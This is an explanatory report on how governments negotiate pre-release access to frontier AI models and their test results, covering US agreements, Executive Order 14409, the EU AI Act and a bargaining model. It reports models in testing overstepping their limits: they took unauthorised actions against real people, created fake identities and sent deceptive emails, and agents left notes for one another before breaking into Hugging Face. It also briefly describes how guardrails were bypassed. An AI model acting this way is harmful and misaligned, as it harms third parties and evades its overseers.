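# How governments bargain for pre-deployment access to frontier AI models and evaluation results

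## What governments ask for and why developers can refuse

Pre-deployment access is a government's ability to test an AI model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Governments began to ask for it in earnest in 2023 because they were concerned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might help a user break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also ask for evaluation results, which are the findings of tests that the developer, a government or a third party has run on a model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Most countries have no law that obliges these companies to hand a model over early, so a government that wants early access usually has to bargain for it.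 The main exception is China, which makes providers of public chatbots pass a security assessment before launch.

### One model's path from training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and code, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and adds filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. Staff test the result, fix the problems they can, and release the model, often to selected customers first.

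What a government would learn depends on when in development it tests the model. Testing an unfinished copy gives the most warning, but the scores can go out of date as training continues. Once training ends, the most informative test uses a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all refusals and filters removed. If the ordinary copy refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, testers need the reduced-safeguard version to find out whether the model is able to explain it.

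Tests of the finished product with its safeguards on measure how much effort it takes to get around them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's earlier work with US government testers, in which a user could get past the safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already taken place or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses. If testers find such a weakness before release, the developer can fix it before the model reaches users.

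Once a model is released, a government can test it without the developer's permission. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators bypassed the guardrails of all four and obtained largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO ran few tests, and it accepted Anthropic's objection that they lacked statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the four, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Anyone with an account could already use the same products when GAO tested them, and its report became public only in November.

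Governments can also ask for evaluation results, separately from access to the model. A typical result is a score on a benchmark, a standardised test for AI models, with notes on how the testers obtained it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Developers run many such tests in-house and choose what to publish. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He has a product to sell, but he seems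 right, because a good score means little if the questions were in the training data.

### Who holds what

The developer has the model, controls the release date and holds most of the knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, while requiring them to disclose the evidence so that public bodies can verify it. A developer that dislikes a request for access can refuse. It can also comply only partly, by providing the model late, allowing little time for testing or leaving all the filters on, and an outside tester may struggle to tell how much is missing.

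US federal policy lets developers decide whether to grant early access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies for early access to models with strong hacking capabilities but does not require them to get a license or clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes proposed legislation that would make some pre-deployment evaluations mandatory.

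The state controls law, government contracts and access to markets, and it can use these even without a statute on testing. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was restricting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two harsher confrontations that year are evidence of how threats against developers work, although neither was about pre-deployment testing. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic concerned limits on military use, and the export-control order on Anthropic's model Fable 5 restricted access to a finished product.

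Developers also have their own reasons to agree. When Microsoft signed up, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence" (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck was less charitable, telling SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility but also stimulates demand in a security market driven by fear. Both can be true, and either way a developer gives up less by granting some access than it might seem.

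### The terms of a bargain

Suppose a taxi firm buys several used cars a year from one dealer. It wants its mechanic to examine each car before it pays, but the dealer would rather sell the cars as they are. If the firm tells him to hand over the keys by Friday or lose its business, that is compellence, the use of a threat to make someone do something. The demand is also an ultimatum because it has a deadline and a stated penalty. If the firm warns him not to roll back the odometer, that is deterrence, which aims to stop someone from doing something. Compellence is usually harder because a dealer who leaves the odometer alone can claim he never meant to touch it, whereas handing over the keys is a visible concession and may invite the next demand.

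Suppose the dealer would rather lose the sale than allow more than three hours of inspection. The firm needs at least one hour, because the mechanic would learn nothing from a shorter inspection. Each limit is that party's reservation point, the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Anything from one to three hours lies in the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If the dealer's limit were half an hour, the range would be empty, and even skilful negotiation would not produce an agreement unless one of the limits changed.

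A threat can move the dealer's limit, but only if he believes that the penalty is more likely to follow a refusal than to follow compliance. Hence the need for assurance, a believable promise that the penalty will not fall on a target that complies. Let $L$ be the dealer's loss if the firm takes its custom away, $p$ the chance he sees of losing it after a refusal, and $q$ the chance of losing it even after he agrees. If the inspection costs him $C$ and brings him some benefit $B$, he does better to agree when

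$$C < B + (p - q)L$$

If the firm's custom is worth £20,000, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.1, the threat outweighs costs of up to £8,000. If he starts to suspect that the firm will leave whatever he does, $q$ rises to 0.5 and the threat no longer outweighs any cost, however large $L$ is.

For an AI developer, access is measured in days with a model instead of hours. $C$ covers a delayed launch, the risk that the weights or trade secrets leak, and the chance that a bad finding leads to restrictions. $B$ includes expert testing at public expense and some goodwill. Nobody outside the company knows $B$ or $C$ well, which is a large part of why bargaining is difficult.

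### From Bletchley to the agreements of May 2026

Governments and AI companies made their first collective undertaking on 2 November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the summary accompanying the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. The UK government's press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models to the companies alone. Governments also hoped to share evaluation outcomes with one another "where relevant". The undertaking was voluntary and did not commit any company to hand over a particular model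 by a particular date.

The United States turned the idea into separate agreements with each company. On 29 August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, work with both on methods of evaluation and mitigation, and offer feedback on safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later noted that they also made no provision for public transparency about the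 tests and left out the other frontier developers.

These agreements continued after Trump rescinded the policy behind them, Biden's executive order on AI, on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a retreat from regulation, but the centre kept testing models for much the same cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

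By May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their memoranda. NIST said the partnerships now reflected Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a Commerce spokesperson describing the partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Outsiders can't tell from either statement which clauses changed.

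On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers giving it pre-release access to five, on the count in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The official announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives these terms:

- CAISI evaluates models before they are public, assesses them again after release, and carries out research with the developers.
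- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

NIST added that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, though they may not be required to. NIST also claimed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure is self-reported and does not separate tests done before release from those done after, so it is weak evidence of how often CAISI saw a model early enough to affect its launch.

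The arrangement has remained voluntary since then. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and, on the same day, signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits with the heads of six technology companies. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 3 December the White House announced the accord's first deadlines, none of which concerns a government test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them: an internal team and an external auditor at each company by the end of the year, then minimum standards for internal controls and a board committee by 31 January 2027.

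But pressure for a statute is growing. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, responded to the GAO tests by calling on Congress to legislate, and on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for tighter rules (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

### The public bodies and their powers

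CAISSI is the developers' main point of contact in the US government. Its mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate gives it no power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and other states may want to take that into account when it offers to share its findings. Its position within the US government is less settled than it was in May. Staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

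The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, handles the classified side. Under Executive Order 14409, it leads work on a secret benchmarking process that determines which models count as "covered frontier models" and on the voluntary framework for early access to them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework at the start of August. The NSA can therefore decide which models the government asks for, but the order does not let it compel a developer to supply one.

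Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models under voluntary arrangements. Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI alongside its agreement with CAISI. AISI has no statutory power to use when a developer refuses. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

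The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and document the results. The AI Office can demand that documentation. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 also allows it to evaluate a model itself, through a technical interface or with access to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses such access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 is a power to investigate, and it does not entitle the AI Office to test every model routinely before launch. A developer that finds the demands too heavy can also release its model elsewhere first and delay its release in Europe.

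## Deciding what to demand: which model, which results, for how long

A government that asks for "early access" might want an afternoon of questions through an ordinary chat window or a copy of the weights on its own computers. A developer can agree to early access and still dispute nearly all the terms, so before asking, officials have to decide which version of the model they want, how deep the access goes, which of the developer's own results come with it, how long testers get and before what event, who may read the findings, and whether the release has to wait for them.

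### The terms of an access demand

Testing an early version of a model gives officials more warning, but the scores stay valid for longer if they test a version close to release. The developer has concerns about both options. Late testing may reveal a problem after it has set a release date and promised the model to customers. Early testing shows officials a project that the developer might still abandon, and it can fairly object that a bad score describes a model nobody will ever use.

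A version with reduced safeguards is worth asking for when a government wants to know what a model can do, but it can harm outsiders during testing. In July 2026 Britain's AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations with internet access and key safety filters switched off. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on GitHub, where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI said the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building new network controls. A developer that knows of this case will want the terms to require containment, and the government should want this too.

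Depth of access ranges from asking questions to holding the model itself:

| Access | What testers gain | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: testers send prompts and read the answers | A measure of what the model does when asked | Staff time, computing power and an embarrassing finding |
| Reasoning traces: testers also read the text the model produces while working on a problem | Clues to why it failed a task, or whether it recognised the test | A leak that rivals could use to train their own models |
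| Fine-tuning: testers train the model further on their own examples | An estimate of what a thief or a determined customer could get out of it | Engineering work, and scores that look worse than the product's |
| Weights: testers hold a copy of the model | Freedom to run any test in their own facility | Theft of the whole product |

Query access is enough to run a standard benchmark. Model weights are usually too much to ask for, since a single leak could destroy most of the model's commercial value. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements mentions none of the three deeper kinds of access. A government may still seek deeper access if its tests are secret, because a developer that hosts the model could log every classified question. The testers must then either trust the developer with the questions or find a way to run the model elsewhere.

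The developer's own evaluation results are probably the easiest thing to ask for, because the developer has already run the tests. With them, the government can avoid repeating work and see where to test further. A vague request will bring a polished summary, so it helps to ask specifically for the raw scores, the bad runs, the methods, the exact version tested and the reports from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failings. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies taking part in the US scheme could face more probing questions about red-teaming results, architecture and training data. A government that mainly worries about dangerous capabilities can often leave out architecture and training data, because developers guard them closely and testers can measure what a model does without them.

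A longer window lets testers run slow exercises and repeat any that gave odd results, but it delays the developer. Which event ends the window matters as much as its length. Companies often use a new model internally, then give it to selected customers, then release it to everyone. Nolan points out that many governance proposals have overlooked internal use. OpenAI researchers traced their agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May 2026, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A window counted back from a release date might not have opened by then.

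A government can limit findings to its testers or share them with other agencies, allied governments or the public. The developer will want them too, so it can fix the problems. Publication lets outsiders check the testers' work, but it can reduce the developer's sales and give attackers a list of weaknesses. The US government may have moved towards secrecy. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing until they had put the new executive order into effect. This account needs confirmation, because The Standing is a secondary tracker and reports that CAISI published more than 40 evaluations, when NIST claimed only that many had been completed.

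The last term, whether release must wait for the findings, is the one developers have most reason to resist. A 30-day window after which the developer may launch limits the delay, but a requirement to wait until the testers finish lets them hold up release for as long as they like, and the testing arrangement starts to work like a licence. The requirement also gives the government a chance to stop a dangerous release even when testing takes longer than a fixed window would allow.

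A government can concede one term to gain another. It may learn more from two weeks with a reduced-safeguard version and the developer's full test records than from three months with the filters on, and the shorter arrangement may well be less of a burden on the developer. Officials who negotiate only over the number of days can get the time they asked for and still learn very little.

### Writing a demand that both sides can check

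Suppose an agency asks for "meaningful access in good time", and the developer provides a filtered model nine days before launch. The developer can reasonably say it has complied, and the agency can reasonably say it has not. Suppose instead that the agency asks for the version intended for release, with filters off, available to ten named testers from 1 to 30 March. Both sides can then see whether access began on time and how long it lasted. It is harder to check whether the copy is the launch version, but that is also a factual question.

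A vague demand also weakens the government's threat. In the example of the taxi firm and the car dealer, the dealer responded to the gap between $p$, the chance of losing the firm's custom after refusing, and $q$, the chance of losing it after agreeing. Vagueness narrows this gap. It lowers $p$ because a developer that withholds most of what the government wanted can claim to have complied, and it raises $q$ because a developer that tried to comply can still face the penalty if an official expected more.

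An agreement can reasonably leave the choice of tests open, because models change quickly and a list fixed in January may be out of date by June. NIST said that CAISI's agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to keep up with advances. An agreement that leaves the tests open can still fix the dates, model versions and number of testers, which are the terms the two sides are most likely to dispute afterwards.

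Some deadlines in the White House accord with technology companies can be checked, for example by seeing whether a company has hired an auditor by the due date. But in the White House statement carried by CNA, the companies only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

### Executive Order 14409, section 3

The most detailed public statement of what the US government wants is section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a process. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

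Section 3(a) directs the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for, don't count toward the threshold. Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to know what the threshold is. Secrecy has some benefit, because a published threshold would show foreign hackers what worries the NSA and would let a developer train a model to score just below it. But it also means a developer can't work out whether the government wants to see its next model.

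The same clause gives the decision to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering individual models too, and objects that the official who sets the standard also decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, since they already work with the agencies and do not depend on developers' money. It concedes that this would add time and expense, but its objection seems sound for any test whose questions and pass mark are both secret.

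Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers, that lets them ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. Being able to ask about coverage partly makes up for the secret threshold. The order sets no criteria for choosing the partners.

The access clause subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with a legitimate login copies or leaks the model. A limit on use would matter to a company willing to let the NSA test its model but not use it in the agency's own hacking operations. The order leaves the content of all these protections to the framework. The Congressional Research Service warned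 that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer would need another agreement or law to hold the government to its promises.

The government's window under the order runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Several news reports got this wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, described vetting for up to a month before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. The window opens on 2 August at the earliest. If it were tied to public release, it would open on 2 October at the earliest, a month after the banks and utilities received the model.

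The clause also sets thirty days as a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. The developer picks the date from which the days count back. Nothing in section 3 makes the release wait for findings, specifies a reduced-safeguard version or mentions the developer's own test results. It is unclear what happens if a developer skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public.

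Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute authorising it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section nevertheless creates a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory scheme would need.

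Other critics think the scheme was mandatory in practice from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime, citing the administration's action against Fable 5 and the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both within weeks of the signing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the later framework as "voluntary" in name only. These events are good evidence that the government could hold back a model, but weaker evidence about section 3, because the Fable order rested on existing export-control powers, which section 5(a) leaves untouched. A developer can decline to take part without breaching the order, but it has to consider what else the government might do.

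### From 90 days to 30

*SCOOP*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal and citing unnamed sources, says that members of the administration initially considered requiring early access rather than requesting it, and that some wanted to make pre-deployment review a condition of government contracts. By 8 May the draft order did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). The debate then moved to how long the access window should be.

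On the night of Tuesday 19 May, the White House began showing industry a version of the order with a 90-day review. Reports differ on whether 90 days was a maximum or a minimum. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* says developers would submit models "as far as 90 days" before public release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "at least 90 days". Some companies wanted 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. By contrast, Gizmodo reported that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign and called for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

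The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI security order on Thursday 21 May. According to Lawfare, it canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, were among the opponents, and that OpenAI supported the draft.

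Talks continued for another week and a half. Trump gave his approval on the evening of 1 June because he felt there was enough industry support for 30 days, according to people quoted in Wired's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed the order the next day. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter window the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

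If 90 and 14 days were opening bids, the companies did well, since the final figure of 30 days was much closer to theirs than to the government's. But opening bids don't show what each side would have accepted. OpenAI's reported support for the draft suggests that at least one large developer could have accepted 90 days, although supporting a voluntary scheme commits a company to little. The president's own limit seems to have mattered most. He did not want to slow the industry down, so opponents of the draft only had to persuade him that 90 days would do so, without threatening to refuse access.

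The size of the concession is also less certain than the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests. Press accounts measured the draft's 90 days back from public release, but the signed order counts its 30 days back from release to trusted partners. If those accounts were right, the window would open at about the same time under either version for a company that gives partners the model two months before the public. But reporters may have wrongly measured the draft's window from public release, as some later did with the order's.

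### The framework of August 2026

The agencies met their deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with a group of companies at the White House, and Nolan reports that those present agreed to it. The order had classified the benchmarking but not the framework, and outsiders expected to see the text. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

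Most of what is known therefore comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the government seems to have chosen accurate scores over early warning.

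During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would be restricted in using the model while officials examine it. If so, the framework covers part of the internal use that the order did not address. It would also make taking part more burdensome, because a developer could make less use of its best model in its own work for up to a month, on top of any delay to the launch.

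The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. For a tester this is an odd gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad finding but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Smaller American labs that publish their weights object for a different reason. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

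Even the companies that accepted the final text cannot easily check what it says. They had sent back changes to a draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, and they have since relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later, sources still could not tell Axios how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model or which models were covered. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The text also lacked a process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models.

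This kind of informality may help two parties that trust each other and talk every week, but it is much worse when they fall out, because neither has written terms to point to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents.

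There is little evidence that anyone has used the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". He did not say how long the review lasted, which version the reviewers had or whether they found anything. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

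Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the White House had not published the framework's text as of 13 October. There was no sign of publication by early December. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. When a developer refuses to give an ally early access, the ally can't tell whether the developer is following American terms or using them as an excuse.

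## Working out what a developer will accept

Before presenting its terms, a government needs to estimate which ones the developer would refuse. Officials who ask for too little give up access they could have had, but if they ask for too much and the developer refuses, they must carry out their threat or visibly back down. They will never know the developer's limit exactly, but they can identify the factors that determine it and roughly quantify most of them.

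### The compliance condition

The inequality for the taxi firm and the car dealer put every cost of agreeing into one term. For an AI developer it helps to separate the cost of delay from what can go wrong after a handover, such as a leak. That gives six quantities:

- $c$ is the cost of complying, mostly sales lost to a delayed launch.
- $r$ is the expected loss from leaks and from later demands that the first concession encourages.
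- $b$ is the benefit of taking part.
- $S$ is the size of the penalty in money (the dealer's $L$).
- $p$ is the chance of suffering the penalty after a refusal, which includes any doubt about whether the state would carry out its threat.
- $g$ is the chance of suffering the penalty even after complying (the dealer's $q$).

All six are the developer's own estimates, because it acts on what it believes even when it is wrong.

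Commentary on Executive Order 14409 suggests what might go into them but gives no figures. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes that the partner phase can stretch the wait before the open market past 30 days. Only the days the demand adds count toward $c$, so a developer that always planned a month with partners loses nothing by it. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes the risk that foreign spies could obtain what a developer has shared, which is part of $r$. For $b$, Steptoe's *Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* suggests that companies taking part may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster. For $p$, TechTarget (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts.

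Take the developer's position before any demand as zero. If it complies, it expects to end up with $b - c - r - gS$. If it refuses, it expects $-pS$. It does at least as well by complying when

$$b - c - r - gS \geq -pS$$

which rearranges to

$$c + r - b \leq (p - g)S$$

The left side is the net burden of complying. The right side is the government's leverage, the penalty multiplied by how much compliance lowers the chance of it. As with the car dealer, a bigger penalty increases that leverage only if $p$ is larger than $g$. If the two are equal, the company complies only if the benefits of taking part are at least as large as the burdens.

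The condition makes two important simplifications. It treats a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion as equal to a certain loss of $600 million, but a company that could be ruined by losing $3 billion would probably pay more than $600 million to avoid the risk. It also has no separate term for what a developer gains by refusing, such as the respect of staff who dislike the demand. Officials can include that gain in $c$, since the developer gives it up by complying.

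### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Each day of delay costs the developer $20 million. Government testers can work during the 20 days the developer would spend on its own final testing anyway, so only the days after the twentieth cost it anything. The penalty $S$ is $3 billion, $p$ is 0.25 and $g$ is 0.05. The expected loss $r$ is $200 million and the benefit $b$ is $100 million.

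The leverage is $(0.25 - 0.05) \times 3{,}000$, or $600 million. Leaks and later demands cost $100 million, net of the benefits, which leaves $500 million. That pays for 25 days of delay beyond the first 20 days of the window, so the longest window the developer would accept is 45 days. If $g$ is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the leverage is $150 million, leaving $50 million for delay and reducing the limit to 22.5 days.

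| Window | Cost of delay | Net price of complying | If $g$ = 0.05 (leverage $600m) | If $g$ = 0.20 (leverage $150m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $0 | $100m | Accepts | Accepts |
| 30 days | $200m | $300m | Accepts | Refuses |
| 45 days | $500m | $600m | Just accepts | Refuses |
| 90 days | $1,400m | $1,500m | Refuses | Refuses |

The 30 days match the signed order and the 90 days match the earlier draft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two texts. The example shows how changing only the number of days can turn a refusal into an acceptance, but it isn't evidence of where any real company's limit lay.

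With $g$ at 0.05, to get 90 days from this developer by threats alone, the government would have to raise the penalty to $7.5 billion or convince the developer that a refusal had a 0.55 chance of being penalized. The government could also start testing earlier. If 65 of the 90 days overlapped with the developer's own work, the developer would accept under the existing threat, but the testers would spend much of their time on an unfinished model.

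The window falls to 22.5 days only because the developer trusts the government less. The penalty and the chance of it after a refusal stay the same. To restore the 30-day window through the penalty alone, officials would have to double it to $6 billion. If $g$ rose to 0.25, the developer would refuse even 14 days, because complying would still have a net cost of $100 million and the threat would give it no reason to accept that cost. An official who hints at punishment over several unrelated matters to look tough may well raise $g$ as fast as $p$.

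### Accepting a demand and gaining from it

A developer may accept a demand that leaves it worse off than before, because refusing under threat would leave it even worse off. With the 14-day window and $g$ at 0.05, for example, accepting causes no delay, but the developer expects to lose $200 million to leaks and later demands and to gain $100 million in benefits. It also still faces a 5% chance of the $3 billion penalty, an expected loss of $150 million. Accepting therefore leaves it $250 million worse off than if nobody had asked, while refusing would cost it an expected $750 million.

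Suppose that better protections bring $r$ down to $50 million and $g$ down to 0.01. The developer gains $100 million, loses $50 million, and faces a remaining risk worth $30 million, which leaves it $20 million ahead of where it started. It would gain from any window shorter than 21 days, so a government that could make these protections believable might not need a threat. If the government still used one, the longest window the developer would accept would rise from 45 days to 58.5.

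A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence that a developer likes the terms. The five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026 may have expected to gain from free expert testing, or they may have feared losing federal business. A developer that signed only to avoid a worse outcome has a strong incentive to deliver as little as the wording allows and to make itself harder to threaten next time.

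### Why bargains fail when both sides could gain

If officials knew all the developer's figures, they could ask for 45 days and get them. In practice, negotiations break down even when a deal would suit both sides, and the standard explanation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting harms them and they could agree beforehand to the likely outcome.

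His model has two states, A and B, disputing something divisible, such as territory. Let $x$ be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $w$, and the war costs A an amount $k_A$ and B an amount $k_B$. Fighting is then worth $w - k_A$ to A and $1 - w - k_B$ to B, so both prefer a settlement to war whenever

$$w - k_A < x < w + k_B$$

This is the bargaining range. It is never empty if neither side enjoys gambling, because both costs are positive. In Fearon's example, two people can either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives them at least $31 each.

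A refusal followed by a penalty resembles war in Fearon's bargaining model, because both sides lose something. The developer loses money, and the government loses the test, perhaps a supplier, and some months in court. Fearon argues that private information and commitment problems can still keep rational parties from reaching a deal they would both prefer. He finds a third explanation, that the stakes can't be divided, less convincing.

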